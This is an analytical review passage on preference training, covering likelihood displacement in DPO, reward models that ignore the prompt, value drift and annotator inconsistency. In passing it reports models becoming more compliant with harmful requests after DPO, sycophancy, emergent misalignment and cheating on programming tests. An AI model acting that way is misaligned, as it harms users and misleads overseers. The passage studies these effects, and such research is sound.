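The obvious way to avoid confounding is to make the two answers differ in almost nothing except the behavior being taught. For example, the chosen response might be "Before you see your doctor, keep taking it" and the rejected one "Before you see your doctor, stop taking it". The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The first five words have the same context in both answers, so their gradients are identical and cancel exactly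 when DPO subtracts one response's gradient from the other's. The words "taking it" follow different words in each answer, so their gradients cancel only in part. Most of the remaining gradient comes from "keep" and "stop", as developers intend.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. This gap also widens when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen responses during otherwise successful training. The lost probability moves to other responses, which is harmless if they are just as good, but they can also mean the opposite of the chosen ones.

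The cause is how a language model computes probabilities. At each position, the model summarises the text so far in a vector $h$, called the hidden state. Every token $v$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_v$, and the token's score is the inner product of $W_v$ and $h$. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the chosen response is the single token $a$ and the rejected one the single token $b$, the gradient of $\log\pi(a) - \log\pi(b)$ with respect to $h$ is $W_a - W_b$. A training step moves $h$ in that direction, which changes the score of every token $v$ in proportion to $W_v \cdot (W_a - W_b)$, including tokens that appear in neither response.

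As an invented example, suppose the first coordinate of each token's vector represents agreement, and that "No" is $(-2, 1)$, "Never" is $(-3, 1)$ and "Yes" is $(3, 1)$. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state along $(1, 0)$, towards agreement. For each unit of movement, the score of "Never" falls by 3, that of "No" falls by 2, and that of "Yes" rises by 3. The score of "No" therefore rises relative to "Never", as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises much more. Training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which raises the score of "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

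Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They took statements that a model has to agree or disagree with in one token, fine-tuned three models on the preferred token, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, also partly in favour of "yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the tokens that gained were other spellings of yes. Each run used only one prompt and one token per answer, so the effect cannot be due to long responses or clashes between training examples, as earlier explanations proposed.

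These results also limit what we can infer from the formula for the DPO optimum. Pan and colleagues prove that a gradient step leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the response never appears in the data. Their proof assumes that each response's score can be adjusted separately. In a real network all responses share parameters, so training on a pair can raise the probability of "Yes" even if the pair doesn't contain it.

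Razin and colleagues saw this danger in practice when they used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model being trained and preferred refusals to non-refusals, never the reverse, with a reward model breaking ties. Since the models already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

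Preference labels can change a behaviour even when they carry no information about it. When the researchers trained only on pairs with no contrast in refusing, either two refusals or two non-refusals, refusal rates fell as they had on the full data. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model made little difference.

Similar wording turns out to be a poor guide to which pairs cause displacement. The measure that Razin and colleagues derive from their theory, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES), uses the model's own hidden states:

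$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l) = \langle H(y_w), H(y_l)\rangle - \lVert H(y_w)\rVert^2$$

Here $H(y)$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of $y$, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The team sorted UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking. In every model they tested, the higher the score, the more probability the chosen responses lost. Edit distance did not predict this loss, and when pairs were sorted by it, the chosen responses gained probability at almost every level of similarity. This makes sense if the problem is similarity of meaning, since two refusals can mean much the same thing but share few words.

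Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores prevented the collapse and raised refusal rates. This worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which also prevented the collapse. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the collapse back. The team divided length out of the scores before filtering, because raw scores tend to be low when the chosen response is longer. Filtering on raw scores would have favoured these pairs, which confound quality with length.

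If $H(y_w)$ and $H(y_l)$ have the same magnitude, the pair's highest possible score is zero, which it reaches when the two are identical. Pairs with minimal contrast, such as two answers that differ in one word, may come close to that, so a filter of this kind could discard them. It is less clear whether such pairs would cause displacement. The UltraFeedback pairs with the smallest edit distances mostly didn't, but UltraFeedback was not built to contain opposite answers in nearly the same words.

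### When no pair tests whether the answer fits the question

Both responses in an ordinary preference pair were written for the same prompt, so the pair almost never contrasts a response that addresses the prompt with one that doesn't. A reward model can therefore often predict the label while making little use of the prompt. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called Contrast Instructions to expose this weakness.

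Each item has two similar instructions with different correct answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. The researchers drew items from datasets for question answering, translation, summarising and paraphrasing, and kept instruction pairs with an embedding similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. Response consistency is how often the reward model, given one instruction, scores the right answer above the other instruction's answer. Instruction consistency is how often it scores an answer higher under its own instruction than under the other one.

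| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| After fine-tuning on contrast examples | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |
| Humans | 82.8% | 81.7% | – |

The reward models were versions of LLaMA-7B trained on the same four datasets. The human figures come from three of the researchers, who voted on 100 items. Fine-tuning on examples in the benchmark's own format predictably helps, and Shen and colleagues call that comparison unfair. The last column is more informative. Ordinary accuracy barely changed when consistency improved by more than 10 points, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed the problem.

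The near-chance result for response consistency, which compares two answers to the same prompt, is stronger evidence that the 2023 reward models overlooked the question than the result for instruction consistency. Instruction consistency compares scores across prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain, so a model that ranks every prompt's answers perfectly could still do badly on it. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that a model can be better at ranking answers within a prompt but worse at comparing them across prompts. It compares a reward model trained to match the average rating of each prompt's answers with one trained without that target. The model without the target was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each model had to pick the best 30% of answers pooled from many prompts, that model's picks were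 rated 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

The reward model's weakness also affected the chatbot trained with it. Shen and colleagues trained one chatbot on Stack Exchange questions with the standard reward model and another with the contrast-tuned version, then had people compare their answers to 500 questions. The second chatbot won 42.2% of the comparisons and lost 31.1%, with the rest undecided. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, its score was 3.89 for single questions, up from 3.44, and 3.18 for longer conversations, up from 2.39. Annotators' usefulness ratings rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, but relevance and factual accuracy barely changed. The relevance result is odd given what the reward-model benchmark tests, though at 92% relevance had little room to improve.

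These were small models by today's standards, and later work gives a more mixed picture. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark with a similar design, has a language model write a separate prompt for each response, so that the best response changes with the prompt. In mathematics, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) had reward models pick the best of 16 solutions. For one model's solutions, deleting the question from the reward model's input lowered the average score by only 0.4 points, to 66.1. Shuffling the questions lowered scores the most, which suggests that the reward models could detect a mismatched question even though they ranked solutions almost as well without one.

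A current reward model's scores can change with a single word in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical responses under two prompts that differed only in a demographic term. Responses sampled for the prompt about a white person scored 0.331 points higher under that prompt than under the one about a black person. Responses sampled for the prompt about a black person also scored higher under the white prompt, but only by 0.153. A constant offset between the prompts would have affected both sets of responses equally, so the difference means that the reward model scores responses higher for being tailored to the person's race. Reinforcement learning can then teach the policy to tailor them.

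## Whether standard preference datasets change a model's values

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses, so if most of them avoid taking sides on immigration, the model learns to do the same. Preference training depends on differences between the chosen and rejected responses. If the two take the same stances in a dataset, a short training run on it should leave the model's stances roughly where supervised fine-tuning put them.

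To test this, Bhatia and colleagues, who introduced the value gap, followed models through both stages of training. They fine-tuned pretrained versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion), each on one of two datasets of example responses, and then continued training with PPO, DPO or simple preference optimisation (SimPO).

SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. Its loss on a pair is

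$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a target margin. Dividing by the length gives an average log-probability per token, so a response doesn't score lower just for being long. Beta only scales the scores here, and nothing in the loss penalises departure from the starting model.

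### How far and how fast stances move

At intervals during training, each model answered all 550 test questions five times. GPT-4o classified the answers by stance, as described earlier. As a check, the team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classify 25,000 answers, and it agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of them. Let $v_t(T)_s$ be the average probability of stance $s$ (support, neutral or oppose) over the 50 questions on topic $T$ at training step $t$. The drift magnitude between steps $t$ and $t'$ is the change in this average:

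$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

If a model's probability of supporting immigration rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the drift magnitude for support is 0.2. The drift time is the fraction of a training stage that passes before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. A drift time of 0.1 means the model reached that interval in the first tenth of the steps. When the probability hardly changes, it may lie inside the interval almost from the start, so a low drift time is then weak evidence that the model changed quickly.

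Supervised fine-tuning moved stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the dataset. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. Fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on it raised the neutral share of answers about immigration by 0.38, and the share was close to its peak after 9% of the steps. Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers from another OpenAI model, raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. When asked whether to stop immigration, Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on WildChat begins "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" and sets out both sides. The version fine-tuned on Alpaca rejects the idea and praises the diversity that immigrants bring.

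The team then trained on 60,908 pairs from UltraFeedback and, in separate runs, on the same number from HH-RLHF. They conclude that preference training causes "minimal to no value drift". The figures below are for UltraFeedback and appear to come from Llama-3-3B after WildChat. Each cell gives the change in support, neutral and oppose, in that order.

| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
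|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05, −0.05, +0.01 | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.20, −0.18, −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07, −0.13, +0.06 | +0.02, −0.12, +0.10 | +0.01, −0.10, +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.18, −0.17, −0.01 | +0.27, −0.24, −0.03 |

"Minimal" fairly describes some of these changes, but not all of them. SimPO moved about a quarter of the total probability on climate from neutral to support, and its change on immigration was slightly larger than the 0.15 that fine-tuning the pretrained model on Alpaca produced. PPO's change of 0.20 on climate isn't negligible either. With 50 questions per topic, the standard error of an average can be as high as 0.07, although asking the same questions before and after makes the difference more precise.

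The neutral share also fell in all nine cases. With PPO and SimPO, nearly all of the lost probability went to support. With DPO, it went to both sides on abortion and mostly to opposition on the other two topics. UltraFeedback may have taught the model to answer more directly without teaching it which side to take. This would fit the audits described earlier, in which annotators tended to reject refusals and answers that withheld an opinion. A value gap close to zero in support and opposition doesn't rule out a consistent preference for answers that take a side.

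The two stages also used different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The rate was $2\times10^{-5}$ for supervised fine-tuning, $10^{-5}$ for DPO and $5\times10^{-7}$ for PPO and SimPO. These are common settings, so the comparison is relevant to usual practice. It doesn't establish that preference training is inherently weaker, because supervised fine-tuning used 40 times the learning rate of PPO and SimPO.

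### The same answers with the labels reversed

To find out whether the small value gap explained the small changes, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large gap. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF that related to the 11 topics, and used system prompts to make Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each one twice, once with instructions to hold a strong view in favour of the value in question and once with instructions to hold a strong view against it. They checked 100 pairs by hand and found that the answers followed these instructions.

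They then labelled the same pairs in two ways. The supporting answer is always chosen in the support-aligned version and always rejected in the oppose-aligned version. Because the texts are identical, any difference between the two trained models must come from the labels or from chance in training. The figures below average the changes over all 11 topics for models fine-tuned on WildChat.

| Method | Llama-3-3B: support, when support is chosen | Llama-3-3B: opposition, when opposition is chosen | Qwen3-4B: support, when support is chosen | Qwen3-4B: opposition, when opposition is chosen |
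|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.44 | +0.23 |
| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.15 | 0.00 |

DPO clearly learned from the labels. On immigration, support in Llama-3-3B rose by 0.53 when the supporting answers were the chosen ones. With the labels reversed, opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06. (The main text gives 0.46 as the change in support, but the full results in the appendix list it under opposition.)

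According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO strongly amplifies a stance the model already favours, but moves the model only partway towards one it rarely takes. Qwen3-4B fits this pattern, but Llama-3-3B does not. When opposition to climate action was the chosen stance, Qwen's support fell by 0.37, but most of that went to neutral answers and opposition rose by only 0.08. Llama's opposition rose by 0.90 on abortion and 0.81 on the death penalty, and its average change was larger for opposition than for support.

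The researchers attribute the pattern to DPO's gradient, which they say is strongest when the starting model already gives the preferred response a high probability, but the weight on a pair starts at 0.5 whatever that probability is. A simpler explanation follows from the formula for the DPO optimum, in which training multiplies the reference model's odds. If training multiplies the odds by 20, a stance that the model takes 30% of the time rises to 90%, while one that it takes 2% of the time rises to only 29%. With more training or stronger labels, the rare stance can also become dominant, as it did on abortion.

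### What the data explain and what they don't

The comparison with UltraFeedback is much stronger evidence for the value-gap explanation with DPO than with the other two methods. The next table shows the change in support after training on UltraFeedback and after training on the support-aligned synthetic pairs.

| Topic | PPO, UltraFeedback | PPO, synthetic | DPO, UltraFeedback | DPO, synthetic | SimPO, UltraFeedback | SimPO, synthetic |
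|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.84 | +0.11 | +0.43 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.18 | +0.15 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.27 | +0.24 |

With DPO, the synthetic pairs changed stances far more than UltraFeedback did on every topic, even though UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs. The algorithm and settings were the same, so the data must be why DPO didn't move support on UltraFeedback. With PPO, support rose more on UltraFeedback than on the synthetic pairs built to raise it. With SimPO, the two datasets had about the same effect on immigration and climate. The number of pairs may explain some of this, since methods that take very small steps need more pairs. Either way, a small value gap can't be the only reason PPO and SimPO moved stances so little.

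Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its penalty for leaving the reference model. Stances did move less when they raised beta, the penalty's weight, and more when they lowered it. But if the penalty were the main cause, PPO should have moved stances further than DPO, because the two are built to optimise the same objective and PPO ran with a lower beta (0.05 against 0.1). SimPO has no such penalty, yet it moved stances much less than DPO did.

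The learning rate is a more likely cause of at least part of the difference. PPO and SimPO both used a learning rate one-twentieth of DPO's. Without runs at matched rates, we can't tell how much of the contrast between "strong" DPO and "modest" SimPO comes from their loss functions.

PPO also differs from DPO and SimPO in that it can only reward answers the policy itself produces, while they train on the opinionated answers in the dataset. On abortion, DPO lowered the WildChat-trained Llama's average neutral probability by 0.86, so it must have started at 0.86 or higher. A model that almost always declines to take sides produces few answers with the preferred stance for PPO to reinforce.

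Models fine-tuned on Alpaca take sides more often, and their results fit this explanation. When opposition was the chosen stance, PPO raised opposition by 0.54 on economic and social policy, 0.42 on climate and 0.35 on abortion. The first two changes are larger than DPO's on the same topics, so the conclusion that PPO barely moves stances applies only to the WildChat models. These figures may be unreliable because the appendix gives identical magnitudes for two different models, probably because of a copying error.

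The starting checkpoint matters outside this experiment too. *Select Before Use*, by Li, Wu and colleagues, finds that the choice of fine-tuned checkpoint substantially affects performance after preference training, and that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is the usual choice, often does badly.

Bhatia and colleagues state that a smaller beta reduces drift in DPO because it keeps the model closer to the reference model. This is hard to accept because it reverses the role of beta in the objective and contradicts their own account of PPO. A smaller beta could still slow a short DPO run, because the initial gradient is proportional to beta, but optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients and would cancel much of that effect. Their statement does not justify lowering beta to preserve a model's values.

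Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour broadly under other conditions. A model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can begin to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on reasoning models can also produce this effect.

### Evidence from Gemini and Olmo

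Engels, Conmy, Chughtai and Nanda report a similar result for much larger models in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 research update from Google DeepMind. They gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning on Gemini's own data mixture, then compared them with the production versions, which had gone through all the later training stages.

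The tests covered wrong decisions in alignment dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, and cheating on a programming task. The team also used automated raters to assess the models' thoughts and responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. Across these tests, the fine-tuned and production models behaved in "remarkably similar" ways. The researchers conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. They warn against extending this conclusion to other model families, or even to future versions of Gemini.

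One reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that the result might only mean that Gemini's safety training with reinforcement learning is weak, or that the tests don't measure the properties it affects. Another asked how much of the result came from pretraining, since the published comparison doesn't include a pretrained model without fine-tuning. A third asked whether "SFT" included training on the outputs of a model that had received special instructions. None of the tests measures stances on contested questions, and the comparison doesn't separate preference training from other reinforcement learning. The study is therefore better evidence that fine-tuning influences a model than that preference data has a weak effect.

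The question of what counts as SFT matters because example responses often come from another trained model. A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the open model Olmo 3. One run used responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and another used the responses Olmo had trained on. The model trained on Gemini's responses often expressed doubt that the year was 2026, as Gemini does, while the one trained on Olmo's did not. Dropping the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date hardly reduced this doubt, but replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with Olmo's removed it.

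Fine-tuning can thus pass on habits that a teacher model acquired in its own preference training. This probably happened with WildChat, whose neutral answers come from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Experiments that compare training stages show when a model acquires a value, but preference labels may have already shaped that value in the teacher model.

Olmo provides evidence that preference training changes a model's values. Its developers released the training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 post from the research training programme MATS, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct through these stages. The researchers used 43,960 questions, each setting two of 265 values against each other. A language model judged how far each answer favoured either value, and a Bradley–Terry model turned these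 judgements into a ranking of the values.

The ranking changed markedly during both supervised fine-tuning on instructions and DPO. It changed least during the final reinforcement learning, which used only rewards that a program could verify. Values related to safety, such as responsiveness to trauma, rose during fine-tuning, then fell during DPO. The post also cites a study by the AI company Goodfire, which found that the same kind of preference training made models comply more often with harmful requests.

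These results conflict only partly with those of Bhatia and colleagues. Many of the 265 values move together with a model's tendency to refuse, so a model that refuses less will rank lower on a group of them. In the UltraFeedback runs, DPO lowered the neutral share on all three topics but barely changed support. Both experiments are consistent with preference data in which the chosen and rejected responses differ a lot in willingness to answer but little in opinion. The Olmo team tried to remove refusals from their questions, but the values still moved together to some extent.

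They also tested what happens when parts of a dataset pull in different directions. As *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports, Olmo became less safe when trained on the half of the HH-RLHF helpfulness data that favoured less safe values than when trained on all of it, despite having fewer pairs. The other half had been holding the change back. In Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic data, by contrast, every label on a topic points the same way. (A later section covers an October 2026 study of mixtures of opinions.)

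### What stance labels and small models miss

A stance is a coarse measure of a value. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish opposition to immigration on economic grounds from opposition on cultural grounds. A model could keep the same stance throughout training while its reasons changed completely.

The topic labels can also be ambiguous. For family values, the classifier judges whether an answer supports "family and relationship values", but the "oppose" answers in the synthetic data defend traditional families against other arrangements, which a classifier could reasonably count as support. With these as the chosen answers, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support by 0.18 and its opposition by 0.20. Both increases may come from the same change in the model.

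Measuring a model's stances also misses changes in how it treats users. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* that training models towards particular values can make them more validating and sycophantic. Answers to survey-style questions don't necessarily predict what a model does over a long conversation or when it acts for a user. The measured values can also shift with the way researchers ask, and Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* that models' value rankings are not stable. The questions in the Bhatia study come mostly from fluent English speakers in the United States, Britain and Europe, so they leave out disputes that matter more elsewhere, such as indigenous land rights.

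None of the models in that study had more than 8 billion parameters, and Llama and Qwen responded differently to the same reversed labels. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) finds that the same training objective also has inconsistent effects on internal features across model families. The Gemini study covers larger models but has no experiment with controlled preference pairs. None of these studies trained a frontier model on the same opposed answers with the labels reversed, so how easily preference data could change such a model's stances remains untested.

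## Why preference labels conflict and how often

Bhatia and colleagues reversed labels on purpose to study the effect. In data collected from people, the same pair often gets opposite labels without anyone planning it. How developers should respond depends on the cause. They would want to discard careless mistakes and rewrite instructions that people misunderstand, but perhaps the model should learn lasting differences in taste.

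### Agreement between people and consistency within one person

Agreement measures whether two people give the same label, while consistency measures whether one person gives the same label twice. Suppose Ana and Ben each compare a short answer with a long one on Monday, then see the same pair on Friday with the positions swapped. If Ana picks the short answer both times and Ben picks the long one both times, they never agree, but each is consistent. If both always pick the answer on the left, they agree on both days, but each contradicts Monday's choice on Friday.

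A published agreement rate is therefore not enough to determine why labels conflict. For example, a rate of 73% is typical for choices between two answers. It could arise if everyone has the same preferences but each label has an independent 16% chance of contradicting them, because two labels then match with probability $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 = 0.73$. It could also arise if nobody makes mistakes, everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs, and opinion is evenly split on the other 54%, because $0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.5 = 0.73$. If people labeled the same pairs again, they would match their earlier labels 73% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second.

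Few datasets can be used to check whether a person judges the same output the same way twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that in the more widely used datasets, the same person is rarely asked to judge the same output again.

### Five sources of conflict and a test for each

The simplest source of conflicting labels is a slip, where an annotator who could tell which answer is better misreads one, clicks the wrong button or stops paying attention. Developers can detect slips by mixing in items whose correct label they already know. The labelling company Scale did this for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) and kept a running estimate of how reliable each worker was.

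Repeated pairs also reveal inattention. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who either judges a pair carefully or guesses at random. It proposes monitoring whether annotators agree with their own earlier labels, because preference pairs have no true label to check against. If an annotator is careful with probability $\eta$ and a careful judgement never changes, their two labels on the same pair match with probability $(1+\eta^2)/2$. Someone who is careful 80% of the time would match their earlier label 82% of the time. The 16% of random departures in the example above correspond to an annotator who guesses on 32% of pairs and is right by luck on half of those.

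An annotator can also pay full attention and still have no preference. Survey researchers use the term non-attitudes for the answers people give anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described them in 1964, after finding that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Non-attitudes and inattention can both lead an annotator to label a repeated pair inconsistently. But an inattentive annotator also makes mistakes on obvious pairs, while an attentive one wavers only when the two answers are about equally good. Adding an "I can't say" option also helps separate the two, because it gives people without a preference another way to respond.

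Some preferences form only when someone asks for them. An annotator who has never thought about whether a chatbot should judge celebrities will use whatever consideration comes to mind, and the wording of the question can affect which one that is. In an example from psychology, people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate". Researchers can test for this effect by rewording the question or swapping the order of the answers. If many people's labels change in the same direction, the wording or the order is influencing them.

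Labelers' beliefs about the system can influence labels in the same way. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of choosing between a short drive along a cliff and a longer, safer route. A person may prefer the cliff road if they expect the car to drive perfectly, but not if they expect it to make mistakes. In a human study, priming people with different ideas of how capable the system was changed their preferences. The participants judged sequences of actions, so the effect may not carry over to written answers.

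Annotators can also have the same values but read the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting, and a third practical. Each will give the same labels when asked again, so consistency tests can't detect the problem. Researchers can ask annotators how they understood the word, or use differential item functioning analysis to look for items that groups answer differently even when they are alike on what the test measures. Developers sometimes create this kind of conflict themselves. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could follow both instructions correctly and give the same pair of responses opposite labels.

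The remaining source of conflicting labels is stable differences in values between annotators. In these cases, an annotator gives the same answer weeks later, even when the question is reworded and the responses are shown in the opposite order, and takes a similar position on related questions. The annotator still disagrees with someone who understands the criterion in the same way.

One way to look for such differences is to check whether people's traits predict their judgements. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings on average, while more educated, male and liberal people gave lower ones. These and other traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts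 explained 27.3%. Li, Mire and colleagues point out that traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation is between prompts. Traits also capture only part of what people value, so values could account for more than 6.9% of the variation.

### What happens when the same person answers again

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should find out whether labels express preferences at all before debating how to combine them. They divide responses into four categories: non-attitudes, which carry no information about values; constructed preferences, which carry some; measurement artefacts, such as a rating from someone who misunderstood the scale; and genuine preferences.

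They propose four consistency tests to tell these apart:

| Test | What researchers vary | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | When the annotator sees the same item | Non-attitudes |
| Framing | The wording, but not the meaning | Constructed preferences |
| Order | Which response comes first | Careless shortcuts |
| Cross-item | Which item on the same value the annotator judges | No coherent position, or a real one that is still unsettled |

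The team applied the first two tests to PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values, and to PluriHarms. Both analyses use ratings of single items rather than choices between two answers. PRISM annotators rated responses, while PluriHarms annotators rated prompts without seeing any response. A change in a rating doesn't always imply a change in preference. Suppose someone rates an answer 87 one day and 54 the next. If their rating of a second answer stays the same, their preference between the two flips only if that rating is between 54 and 87. Their rating of the second answer might also have changed.

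The team searched PRISM for nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart. The paper gives two incompatible figures for how common these are. The main text reports 136 of 683 candidate pairs (20%), while an appendix reports 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold. The main text also says the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs, which fits the larger figure better. For PluriHarms, where the similarity threshold was looser, the main text and appendix both report 240 of 673 (36%).

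In 44 of the 136 PRISM cases, the prompt, response and model were identical, yet the ratings differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive. In one of the artefacts, the model had only repeated the user's words, and the annotator rated the reply 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.

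We can't infer how common each category is from these proportions, because the team selected only cases in which the ratings differed, which excluded stable ratings. The categories also depend on the coder's judgement of the content. The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain them. Context could explain some of them. When a user thanks the model for its advice and the model says "You're welcome", the rating may reflect how good the earlier advice was.

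The PluriHarms analysis tests whether wording affects harm ratings, using seven pairs of similar prompts. The researchers judged three of the pairs to be equivalent in meaning. Across 281 observations on these three, the two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5%, and by more than 30 in 17%. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for ways to raise its power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, but in 8% of cases people rated the other prompt more than 15 points higher.

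Random variation would mostly average out over many annotators, so wording matters more if it also changes the average rating. The average changed from 79.6 to 64.7 for the reactor prompts. For the other two equivalent pairs, the averages differed by about one point or less, even though 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points on one of them. The evidence of a shared framing effect in this dataset therefore comes from a single pair of prompts, which one researcher judged to be equivalent. A follow-up survey with only 15 participants found a significant shift for one of two pairs.

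The paper claims that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts and moves the average rating by more than 13 points, but its appendix describes smaller effects. To measure inconsistency, the team grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they would vary across randomly chosen prompts. They split the annotators at the median inconsistency. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five people and checked whether the majority rated it above 50.

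The majority vote changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when the team drew from only the more consistent half of annotators instead of all of them, and for 11 when they drew from only the less consistent half. Keeping only the more consistent half therefore flips 11.3% of prompts. The published 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The 13.19-point figure is the difference between the average ratings of the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

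Even the smaller figure is hard to apply to ordinary data. Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms to include many borderline prompts, and aimed for 64% of all prompts to fall in the middle three of 11 harm levels. When a majority is close to the threshold, a small change in who votes can flip it. Using a random half of the annotators would also flip the majority label on some prompts, but the appendix doesn't include that comparison.

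The measure of inconsistency is also debatable, because it doesn't use repeated items. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about drugs, ranging from a safety question to a request for help with a crime, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while another rates all five at 80. The second tends to count as more consistent because their ratings vary less within the theme, but the first may be reading more closely. This could partly explain why the more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating). The paper interprets that correlation as a sign that inconsistent annotators are too permissive, but some of the consistent ones may treat whole topics as harmful.

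Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements probably reflect stable preferences, particularly when one response is clearly better. They expect more problems with judgements about political neutrality, emotional support and other matters on which an annotator may have no settled view. They also say that nobody yet knows whether using their tests to filter or weight annotators would improve reward models.

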